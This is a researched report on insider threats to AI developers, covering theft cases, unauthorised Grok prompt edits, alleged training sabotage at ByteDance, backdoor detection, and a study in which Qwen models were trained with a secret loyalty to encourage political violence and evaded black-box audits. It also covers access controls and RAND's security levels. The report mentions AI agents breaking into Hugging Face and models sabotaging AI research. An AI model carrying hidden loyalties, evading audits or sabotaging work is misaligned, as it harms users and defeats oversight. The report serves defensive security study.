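The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the complaint in the case. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September 2026 in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The recorder was hidden in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September.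 Security footage showed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he had no authority to enter it or join its meetings.

Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that OpenAI allegedly found a second device in an unattended bag on 5 October. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Alfozan and OpenAI dismissed him. He was due to fly to Saudi Arabia three days later. OpenAI said nobody had taken model weights, source code or customer data, and that it had used its own models to study the device and identify who had planted it.

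Prosecutors gave more detail when they asked the court to keep Alfozan in jail. According to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026), they allege that he used his wife's ChatGPT account to research how to build a continuous audio recorder, and asked one of OpenAI's internal AI agents which meeting rooms the company's leaders used. RAND had warned that internal AI tools might reveal secrets to staff with no right to them. Employees could probably have found out about the meeting rooms in other ways, so if the allegation is true, the agent may only have saved him some time.

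The filing also describes frequent WhatsApp messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join a Saudi AI project and asked when he would leave OpenAI. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would wait until his stock vested. This could be evidence of an outsider recruiting an insider, but wealthy backers of AI projects also try to hire engineers in the ordinary way. When Constantin wrote in mid-October, prosecutors had not alleged that any foreign government had directed Alfozan.

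Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan's detention on 19 October because he might flee. At the hearing, Tse objected to a letter in which the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay the full bail, whatever the amount, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

The defence asked again in November, writing in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence to support the theory that Mr. Alfozan was stealing trade secrets", and none that he was an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. Dozens were of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many involved "what may be trade secrets". Prosecutors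 also say he uploaded files to the storage service Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

The two sides' statements may be less contradictory than they look, because "may be" is a cautious phrase and the charge concerns the recording itself. Prosecutors don't have to prove that he stole a trade secret. The dates are harder to reconcile, since a device installed on about 28 September can't have made recordings throughout the month. If the prosecutors' description is accurate, there was some other means of recording, and it went unnoticed for weeks rather than two days.

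Tse ordered Alfozan's release on 24 November, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan pays half of the $1 million bond and three long-standing friends guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

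### A move to a rival, and two leaks of weights

Insiders may also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in federal court in California. xAI alleges that Li copied confidential files about the Grok chatbot to a personal system in July, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. It also alleges that Li renamed and compressed files and deleted browser history to hide the copying. If xAI's claims are right, it noticed much faster than Google did, since it sued about five weeks after the alleged copying.

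Weights have leaked too. Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. Nobody has publicly established who did it. In January 2024, a compressed copy of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it, and that the copy was of an old model and carried a watermark. Both developers had given others copies of the weights, so leaking them did not require breaking in or getting around a limit on file transfers.

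No employee is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The leaked LLaMA and Mistral models were less capable than the best models of their time, the documents in Ding's case concerned chips and data centres, and OpenAI says it lost no weights in the Alfozan affair. The contractors who gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model used it but did not copy it. People can also imitate a model by collecting its answers, which does not require an insider.

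Limits on access to weights may explain part of this record. Demand may explain part of it too, because an engineer who wants a better job or their own company can use a training method or chip design more easily than a stolen model, which they would have to hide. Someone may also have stolen weights without the developer finding out, or the developer may have found out and kept quiet.

### What court cases can show

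Court records are good evidence of how thefts happen because a court can compel people to hand over files and testify, and the accused has every reason to challenge mistakes. The Ding trial established that a note-taking program was enough to get past the data protection software of one of the world's most capable technology companies. The records also contain evidence of motive. Ding wanted to found a company, xAI accuses Li of taking its secrets to a competitor, and prosecutors have suggested that Alfozan was considering a future in Saudi Arabia. These motives all involve careers or money, with little sign of the grudges that so much advice on insider threats describes, though three cases are too few to generalise from.

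Court cases are much poorer evidence of how often theft happens. A theft reaches court only if the company notices it, decides to involve the authorities or sue rather than settle quietly, and finds enough proof. Nobody knows what share of thefts companies detect and pursue. Three cases would suggest about four thefts in all if that share were four in five, but thirty if it were one in ten.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Google learned of Ding's activities because he spoke in public, and it might not have caught someone who kept quiet. Copying files leaves traces that investigators can recover, whereas someone who remembers a technique and describes it to a new employer may leave none. The American authorities treat the theft of AI technology for foreign rivals as a national security matter, so their cases will involve suspects with foreign connections more often than thefts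 in general do.

The same problem affects estimates of how long thefts go undetected. Google took 18 months to discover what Ding was doing, but an average over known cases would leave out thefts that are still secret. Any such theft from 2023 has already gone undetected for longer than Ding's.

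## Insiders who alter the model

An insider who alters a model can affect everyone who uses it, whereas stealing a model leaves the developer's own copy working as before. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a think-tank report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes two aims that an insider altering a model might have. One is sabotage, which makes the model worse at its job. The other is subversion, which makes it work for the attacker through a political slant, a backdoor or a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group).

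The table adds changes to the system prompt and runs roughly from the easiest kind of tampering to the hardest.

| Tampering | Access it needs | Trace it leaves | Test that might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the system prompt | Permission to edit the live instructions, or a way around the review | An entry in the edit history, and odd answers | Comparing the live prompt with the approved text |
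| Degrading a training run | A login to the training code, data or machines | Altered files, crashes, poor results | Repeating the run with trusted code and data |
| Biasing outputs | Influence over training examples or ratings | Slanted examples in the data | Asking many questions on the topic |
| Planting a backdoor | The ability to add training examples or replace the weights | Examples containing the trigger, unless the attacker disguised them | Searching the data, analysing the weights, trying to reconstruct the trigger |
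| Instilling a secret loyalty | The same, usually with many more examples | The examples, but very little in ordinary conversations | Inspecting the data or the model's internal workings; conversation alone rarely works |

Changing the system prompt does not alter the weights, so restoring the old text undoes the change. After most other kinds of tampering, the developer may have to go back to an earlier checkpoint or retrain the model.

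Testers can find a broad political slant fairly easily, because it appears whenever anyone raises the topic. Banerjee and Aarne therefore consider it the least worrying form of subversion, although people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A narrow slant would be harder to find. For example, an insider might make a model favour one company's products in a small market that nobody thinks to test.

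An insider could also edit the weights directly. Crude edits, such as setting some weights to zero, make the model's error jump, which developers can see because they record the error of the checkpoints they save. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the approved one. A developer can catch a swap by comparing the model file's hash with that of the approved version. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. But if the attacker corrupted the training data before the developer approved the weights, the hash will match. During training, the weights change at every step, so the developer has no approved hash to compare them with.

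### The changes to Grok's instructions

Editing a system prompt takes no knowledge of machine learning, and the edit reaches every user at once. Such edits caused trouble at least twice in 2025 with xAI's chatbot Grok. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said an employee had added it without approval.

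On 14 May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had given the same kind of explanation in February (The Decoder, 2025).

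xAI already had a review process for changes to prompts, and it admitted that someone had got around it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. SpaceDaily lists two further remedies: publishing Grok's system prompts and setting up a monitoring team that works around the clock.

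Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for strange instructions, but they have to trust that Grok is running on the published text. They also don't know who made the change, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a junior employee bypassed the review or someone senior overrode it, and a remedy for one may not work for the other.

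The May change was easy to notice because the subject appeared in Grok's answers to unrelated questions. An instruction that applied only to questions about one small company might have lasted much longer.

A review also can't help when the company approves a bad instruction. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then removed a directive from the system prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). That directive appears to have been the company's own.

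### The ByteDance intern

Training runs often fail by accident, which makes sabotage harder to detect. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance said that the intern, Keyu Tian, had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. It sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), the company said the tampering had affected a research project but none of its official projects or other business.

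The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The payment is a sixteenth of what ByteDance asked for. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, Tian admitted interfering with another intern's work. He said the intern had been taking other people's computing power and stopping their programs. He said he had asked GPT to write a program that stopped or froze the intern's jobs, and had used it about five times over ten days. He denied touching anyone else's experiments and rejected the word "poisoning".

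The same day, five people gave evidence under their own names on a web page that accused him of much more. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an opinion piece on a Chinese business site, summarises their account. They say the sabotage lasted from March to the end of July 2024. They say it began with random noise added to the weights of a component that LlamaGen, an image project, used to process text, and later moved to Goku, a video project.

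Some of the alleged methods attacked the central step of training. A training program measures the model's error and works out how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger. It then adjusts each weight to reduce the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

According to the former colleagues, Tian altered the program to move the weights in the direction that increased the error, which amounts to changing the minus sign to a plus. They also say he doubled the step size while the log still showed normal values.

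Other alleged changes made the faults hard to trace. Engineers shuffle training data in a repeatable order so that they can replay a failed run. The colleagues say Tian made the order depend on the current time, so that no replay would match the original. They also describe code that occasionally made one machine skip its synchronisation with the others, which froze the whole job. If each of 100 machines had a one-in-a-million chance of skipping at each step, the job would freeze about once every 10,000 steps, and an engineer might well blame the hardware.

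Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) reports that Tian had not publicly answered these technical claims by 15 October, and cautions that the colleagues' account gives only one side. It also notes that LlamaGen, allegedly the earliest target, used fewer than 100 chips, which weakens his explanation because nobody working on it was hoarding much computing power.

The award for breach of contract doesn't settle which account is right. If the colleagues' account is accurate, it qualifies Banerjee and Aarne's view that developers can detect sabotage fairly easily by tracking performance, because the team saw its experiments going wrong from March but did not catch anyone until late July. ByteDance said the motive was a grievance over resources, whereas the known theft cases involved hopes of money or a better job.

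### What a backdoor is, and why ordinary tests miss it

Sabotage lowers a model's performance, but a model with a backdoor can perform as well as a clean one. Let *f* be the clean model and *g* the altered one, and let *T*, the trigger set, be a small part of all the inputs the model could receive. Then *g* has a backdoor if two conditions hold:

- for inputs *x* outside *T*, *g*(*x*) is practically the same as *f*(*x*);
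- for inputs *x* in *T*, *g*(*x*) shows behaviour that the attacker chose and that *f*(*x*) does not show.

A language model's output is partly random, so two models are "practically the same" when they give each possible answer with almost the same probability. For example, an altered coding assistant might write sound code except when a certain variable name appears, in which case it adds a security hole.

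Suppose testers try *n* inputs, each with a probability *p* of falling in *T*. The probability that at least one falls in *T* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a billion, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of including the trigger. The clean model and the backdoored one would do equally well on all other inputs, so a good score is hardly any evidence that the model is clean.

The attacker chooses the trigger and can pick something that nobody types by accident. There are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten lower-case letters. Testing them all at a million a second would take about four and a half years, and the attacker could choose a longer string.

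Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes hid the backdoor instead of removing it (cited in Lamerton and Roger, 2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*).

In 2020 IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, began TrojAI, a programme that spent several years looking for better ways to detect tampering. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways of examining a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when testers have others to compare them with, but in large models the signs of tampering become too faint.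 Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, but it takes a lot of computing.

Reese and colleagues call traditional backdoor detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. There are too many possible inputs, and the trigger may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation rather than a phrase. They also report that nobody knows how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance.

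The formal definition compares an altered model with a clean one, but an auditor may not have a clean one. Models can also develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors without any attacker, for example by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". An auditor who finds strange behaviour may therefore be unable to prove that anyone planted it, and a guilty insider could plausibly call it an accident of training.

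### Executives and junior engineers

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely to tamper with a frontier model and rate insiders as moderately likely. The two groups overlap when a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee. They leave ordinary cybercriminals off their list of main attackers because stealing data or holding it to ransom pays better than tampering with a model. These ratings are their own judgement, and they had few known cases to draw on.

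An insider can poison a model's training data more precisely than an outsider, who can alter public web pages but can't control which ones the developer uses. After a model's main training, developers shape its behaviour with selected examples and people's ratings, and most of this material is private. An insider can add to it, study the filters that screen it and write examples that will get through. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check this material less thoroughly than text from the web, because they expect attacks from outside.

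Junior researchers and engineers have direct access to the training process, the data and the weights, and their daily work attracts little attention. Executives may never work with these directly, but they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review of their own actions. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about a sudden jump in capability, when a chief executive might face great temptation or pressure to make a very powerful model personally loyal. They cite Enron, Theranos and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as examples of what concentrated, unaccountable power can lead to.

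A junior engineer who alters the model alone has to hide it from colleagues and superiors. An executive would probably need an engineer's help, and that engineer might refuse or report the order. As AI systems do more of the training of their successors, the executive may need fewer people to agree. Requiring a second person's approval restrains a junior engineer more than an executive, because the executive may choose that person.

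An executive can also shape a product openly, as a newspaper owner sets the paper's editorial line. Banerjee and Aarne concede that the boundary between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred in human organisations. Secrecy matters in practice because customers who know about a slant can allow for it or buy something else.

The law on tampering is also less settled than the law on theft. American economic espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested whether it covers an employee who subverted a model using access the employer had granted.

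### Whether auditors can find a secret loyalty

A simple backdoor links a fixed trigger to a fixed response. A model with a secret loyalty would favour its beneficiary in whatever ways a situation allowed. Lamerton and Roger built an intermediate case, which they call a narrow secret loyalty, to see whether auditors could find it.

They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on about 60,000 artificial conversations each. In some conversations, a user with extreme views was considering an act such as political violence or sabotage that would help a particular politician, and the assistant encouraged it. To teach the model when not to react this way, the rest were similar except that the user showed no signs of extreme views or the act would have helped a different politician, and the assistant refused.

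The training worked about equally well at all three model sizes. In new conversations that met the conditions, the models encouraged the user about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 2.5% of conversations without the signs of extreme views, and in at most 1% of those where the act would have helped someone else. In ordinary conversations, they behaved almost exactly like the original Qwen models.

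Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only conversation, without looking at the weights or training data. They used five techniques: asking directly about loyalties, writing the beginning of the model's answer, writing the beginning of its private notes, having it continue raw text, and letting it write the user's side of the conversation. They collected 30 answers per technique from each model and repeated the audit with different amounts of inside knowledge.

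No technique detected the loyalty when the auditors knew only that models can have hidden aims or secret loyalties, or when they also knew which kind of user would activate it. A single result of zero out of 30 is compatible with a true detection rate of nearly 10%, but the zeros held across 1,350 answers from the three models. In practice, an auditor would rarely start with the name of the person who had corrupted the model. When the auditors in the test knew the politician's name, asking directly worked best, with detection rates of 10%, 17% and 10% from the smallest model to the largest.

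Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds longer conversations, did no better when it wasn't given the name. When Lamerton and Roger gave it both the name and the activating condition, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits. But the smallest original Qwen model, which had no planted loyalty, gave similar-looking answers in 70% of audits, so even with this information Petri did not cleanly separate models with a planted loyalty from those without one.

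Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate random samples of 100 training conversations for how worrying they were. The planted loyalty still worked when harmful examples made up only about 3% of the data. Claude Haiku could still pick out those examples at that level, though with lower precision than when they were more common.

The harmful examples were easy to recognise, however, because they openly encouraged extreme acts, and a careful insider would disguise them. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what the planted behaviour looked like. A loyalty may be harder to disguise than a simple backdoor because there are more examples to hide. In Lamerton and Roger's comparison, a fixed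 trigger worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, while the narrow loyalty needed far more.

Auditors also do better when they can look inside the model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The objective was to exploit flaws in the system that graded the model's answers, so the result may not apply to a loyalty that someone has deliberately concealed. An executive who had ordered a secret loyalty might also be able to decide how much the auditors could see.

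### How near the danger is

One reason to take secret loyalties seriously now is that an insider who can add examples to a model's later training can already plant a narrow one using ordinary methods. An auditor who can only talk to the model will probably miss it. The rewards for planting a loyalty are growing as people rely on models for more important work. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. They also warn that a loyalty, like other tampering, could spread to later models.

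A broader loyalty could do much more damage. Davidson and colleagues, whom Lamerton and Roger cite, argue that models secretly loyal to the leaders of institutions are a key risk factor for coups carried out with AI. Systems loyal to one person might carry out illegal orders that soldiers and officials could refuse.

Nobody has publicly identified a secret loyalty in a deployed model. This is only weak evidence of safety, because the auditors found so few of the planted loyalties. Still, a model that often acted on a secret loyalty would leave a pattern of favours that somebody might notice, and an insider in a large company would have to hide the plan from many colleagues.

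A stronger objection is that models may lack the necessary abilities. Banerjee and Aarne themselves wrote that current models did not have the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, although they expected this might change soon. They think the same method could plant either a backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty. The difference is that a capable model with such a loyalty could make its own plans and adjust its behaviour to avoid detection. The Qwen models only gave one kind of harmful encouragement to one kind of user, so the experiment is good evidence that audits are weak but little evidence about whether a model could scheme for years.

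The objection therefore hardly applies to narrow loyalties, and it has become weaker for broad ones. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed at least some of the planning ability that a broad loyalty would require. But nobody had trained them to serve a hidden beneficiary, and it remains unknown whether an insider could make a model use such abilities in one person's interests, and whether that loyalty would survive later training.

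## Limiting what trusted people can do

Auditors have trouble finding a hidden loyalty once someone has planted it in a model, and courts act only after a theft. Companies therefore try to stop any one person from copying or altering a model. Most of these measures and the ways around them are older than AI.

### Fewer people with access

The simplest measure is to let fewer people near the weights. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1% chance of turning against the company in a given year. If *n* people have access, the chance that at least one of them turns is

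1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

For 200 people, that comes to about 18%, and for 20 people, about 2%. Over five years, these figures rise to about 63% and 10%. The 0.1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate.

The formula assumes that people turn independently of one another. A round of dismissals breaks this assumption because it can anger many employees at once. Recruitment by a state breaks it more seriously, because an intelligence service can draw up a list of people with access, approach the likeliest and try the next one if the first refuses. Suppose it can make ten approaches before someone reports it, and each has a 2% chance of success. Its chance of recruiting somebody is then about 18%, whether the list has 200 names or 20. Against such an adversary, a shorter list helps mainly because a company can look after 20 people better than 200.

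The specialists RAND (2024) interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was neither feasible nor necessary.

### Interfaces, approvals and caps on outgoing data

Researchers who experiment on a model rarely need to read the file of weights. The company can instead give them software that runs the model or trains it further on request but has no command for copying it. RAND recommends that such software offer only simple forms of access and contain as little outside code as possible, because each added part could contain a mistake. It also thinks good interfaces would ease disagreements over how many people should have access, since people could keep working with a model they could not easily steal.

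An insider might find a flaw in the interface used to access the model, and the engineers who maintain that interface are best placed to find one. Insiders can also do harm through the functions the interface offers. Someone with permission to train the model can train in a backdoor, and someone with permission to question it can use the answers to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. To make distillation harder, RAND also suggests limiting how many questions one login can ask.

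Two-person approval prevents anyone from accessing the weights alone. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still lists controls that the company was planning in October 2024. To get access, an employee would have to give a reason, confirm with a hardware key and get a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. By May 2025, Anthropic counted two-party authorisation among its security measures.

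If the rule works, a thief needs an accomplice. In the example with 200 people, the chance that at least two turn malicious in the same year is about 1.7%, roughly a tenth of the chance that one does, and the two still have to find each other. With 20 people, the chance is about one in 5,000. But these figures also assume that people turn malicious independently of each other, and a spy service that has recruited one employee has good reason to try to recruit a second.

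The rule can also fail without an accomplice. A colleague who approves dozens of requests a week may stop reading them, or may be reluctant to question a friend. The former intern who scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google did him a similar favour. Most companies also need a way to skip the rule in an emergency, and an insider can exploit it by waiting for an emergency or causing one.

In the earlier example, capping outgoing data at 10 megabits per second meant that stealing a terabyte of weights would take about nine days. A thief who used only 1% of that limit to avoid detection would need two and a half years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. But the cap has to cover all the company's machines together. If 50 machines each had their own 10-megabit cap, a thief using all of them could finish in about four and a half hours.

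RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps on outgoing data. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that hardly affects legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Arithmetic supports the first group, at least for text. A service that sends out a million answers a day at 4 kilobytes each sends 4 gigabytes a day. If the cap were 8 gigabytes a day, a thief using the spare 4 gigabytes would need 250 days to send out a terabyte. A service that produces video sends far more data, and a thief could hide much more in it.

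### Logs, monitoring, vetting and reporting

An insider with enough access might delete the record of a theft. A tamper-evident log reveals this because each entry includes a hash of the one before it. If the insider changes or deletes an old entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. The insider could recompute every later hash, so the company also needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the insider can't reach.

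Such a log doesn't help with events it never recorded. The Next Web reported that the flag that switched off the biological filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms also switched off logging, so there were no records to tamper with. The people who decide what the system records therefore matter as much as those who could edit the log.

Monitoring means looking through the logs for signs of trouble, and its main weakness is false alarms. In a company with 5,000 employees, five of them dangerous, a monitoring program that catches 80% of dangerous employees and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag four dangerous employees and about 50 honest ones. Investigators would have to clear about a dozen honest people for every dangerous one they found, and would still miss one dangerous employee.

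Decoys produce fewer false alarms. Anthropic's plans included fake model weights, which honest employees have little reason to open. But decoys will not catch an insider who helped place them or who opens only the files the job requires.

Vetting is meant to find dangerous people before they get access. It can turn up a false identity or an undisclosed employer, but Martin and Mercer observed that most known insiders turned harmful after joining. Government vetting is much stricter than anything a company can do, and it still missed Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst working for Cuba, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent working for Moscow, who are both among the spies RAND cites.

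Colleagues may notice things that software can't, such as sudden money trouble or odd questions about someone else's project. They need somewhere to report what they notice, and an employee who is being blackmailed also needs somewhere to report it. Anthropic's plans included some kind of reward for reporting risks. Reporting fails if staff expect punishment or if the report goes to the person it is about.

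### RAND's five security levels

RAND combined measures like these into five security levels, each of which should stop a more capable attacker than the last. Every level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it demands against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access according to role, and a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, and a record of sensitive actions that nobody can edit |
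| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces, approval by several people, constant monitoring, an insider threat programme, decoys |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, no personal devices near the weights, occasional integrity tests of staff |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, routine inspection of devices |

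RAND doesn't intend SL2 to stop insiders, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is meant to stop insiders such as disgruntled employees. It may not stop an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, who has that service's money and skill to draw on. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

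RAND's levels are about theft. Its study left out the integrity of models, so a company could reach a high level and still be open to an insider who alters a model. Some measures help against both theft and tampering, including requiring approval from several people and regularly checking systems against a trusted copy. But a cap on outgoing data can't stop a saboteur who doesn't need to send anything out.

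RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed about almost everything at the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Where companies stand

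AI companies don't publish their security levels. One of the few public estimates comes from *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-leader of a task force of about 40 people working out how American companies could reach SL5. Thiergart thought most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. A few might have started on parts of SL4, while some were much further behind. Researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights, which SL2 forbids.

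This was a personal impression, though from someone in regular contact with the companies, and it is now a year and a half old. If it was right, security at most leading companies in mid-2025 was not designed to stop an insider.

Rating a company at a single security level can mislead, as Anthropic's case shows. By May 2025 it had two-party authorisation, which RAND asks for at SL3, and limits on outgoing data, which RAND introduces in a stricter form at SL4. But RAND's SL3 also tells companies to avoid ways of using a model that bypass monitoring, and Anthropic's contractor platforms had such a bypass until April 2026. RAND warns that extra spending to protect one route to the weights doesn't make up for a gap in another.

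### The insiders whom Anthropic left out

Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models, ASL-3, originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. On 14 May 2025, the company widened the exclusion to all insiders working for a state and all sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have or can request access to systems that process weights. It first applied the standard to a model that same month.

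The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. The biological danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people having access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, which gets past the safeguards on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought so few employees could steal a model that they didn't affect the risk much. For models that can do AI research, the company worried mainly about sabotage by the models themselves, which doesn't require stolen weights.

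The first argument is reasonable in that far more people can try to jailbreak a model than can steal one. But a single thief could post the weights online, as someone did with Meta's LLaMA, giving everyone a model without safeguards. Having few employees who could steal a model doesn't guarantee a small risk either. Two hundred people would be few at a large company, but in the earlier example they gave an 18% chance of trouble each year.

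The exclusion also started a dispute about Anthropic's cloud hosts. Anthropic runs Claude on machines belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Google and Microsoft are also competitors. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic had promised to protect its weights against "corporate espionage teams". The LessWrong post that questioned whether Anthropic was meeting its policy argued that an executive at one of these hosts could order such a team to examine the machines.

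Whether Anthropic had promised to keep the executive's team out then depends on whether the executive is an insider. If so, the exclusion applies, and Anthropic had made no promise about this case. If not, the team is an ordinary corporate spy ring, which the promise covers. The definition supports counting the executive as an insider because it refers to people with access to "systems that process model weights", not people with permission to use the weights. But the policy's list of attackers uses the term "internal employees", and few readers would guess that this includes the head of a rival company.

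A third position is that the executives are not insiders and that Anthropic is protected against them anyway. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff cannot log in to customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design. Critics reply that a skilled team with unlimited time alone with the hardware could probably still extract the weights. Neither side thinks an attempt is likely, since the executives would risk prison and their customers' trust. The dispute matters mainly because people who had read the policy closely could not agree on whom it covered.

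### What Anthropic's policy says now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the 8 July version was still current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but the policy no longer defines basic and sophisticated insiders. It instead sets a much more ambitious goal for developers, who should be able to argue convincingly that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would get little help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions on everyone up to the chief executive, and the goal explicitly covers the danger that insiders might alter a model.

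Two things weaken the goal considerably. It applies only once models can replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or have dramatically sped up AI progress. An insider could misuse a less capable model well before then, for example to get help with a biological weapon. The goal is also a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it could fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety.

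Anthropic plans to reach, by itself, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It would collect logs of all critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. The AI would cover far more than human reviewers could read. It would also be a new target for insiders, because someone who could tamper with it might hide from all the monitoring at once.

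The policy may also narrow the dispute over cloud hosts. It recommends that developers who are all bound by a credible safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. Anthropic could then stop planning for theft by Google, although this would depend on the regime's ability to deter a company tempted to cheat.

The policy still gives executives a lot of power. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, usually decide together whether a risk assessment is good enough. They tell the board and a separate trust that oversees the company what they decided. The board and trust have to approve the decision only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky.

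The 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly in line with RAND's levels, starting at SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction and rising for models that speed up AI research. RAND didn't design SL2 to stop insiders, so Google's starting point has a gap similar to Anthropic's. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses its own "High" and "Critical" thresholds instead of RAND's scale, which makes it harder to tell which insiders the company means to stop.

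### Legal duties

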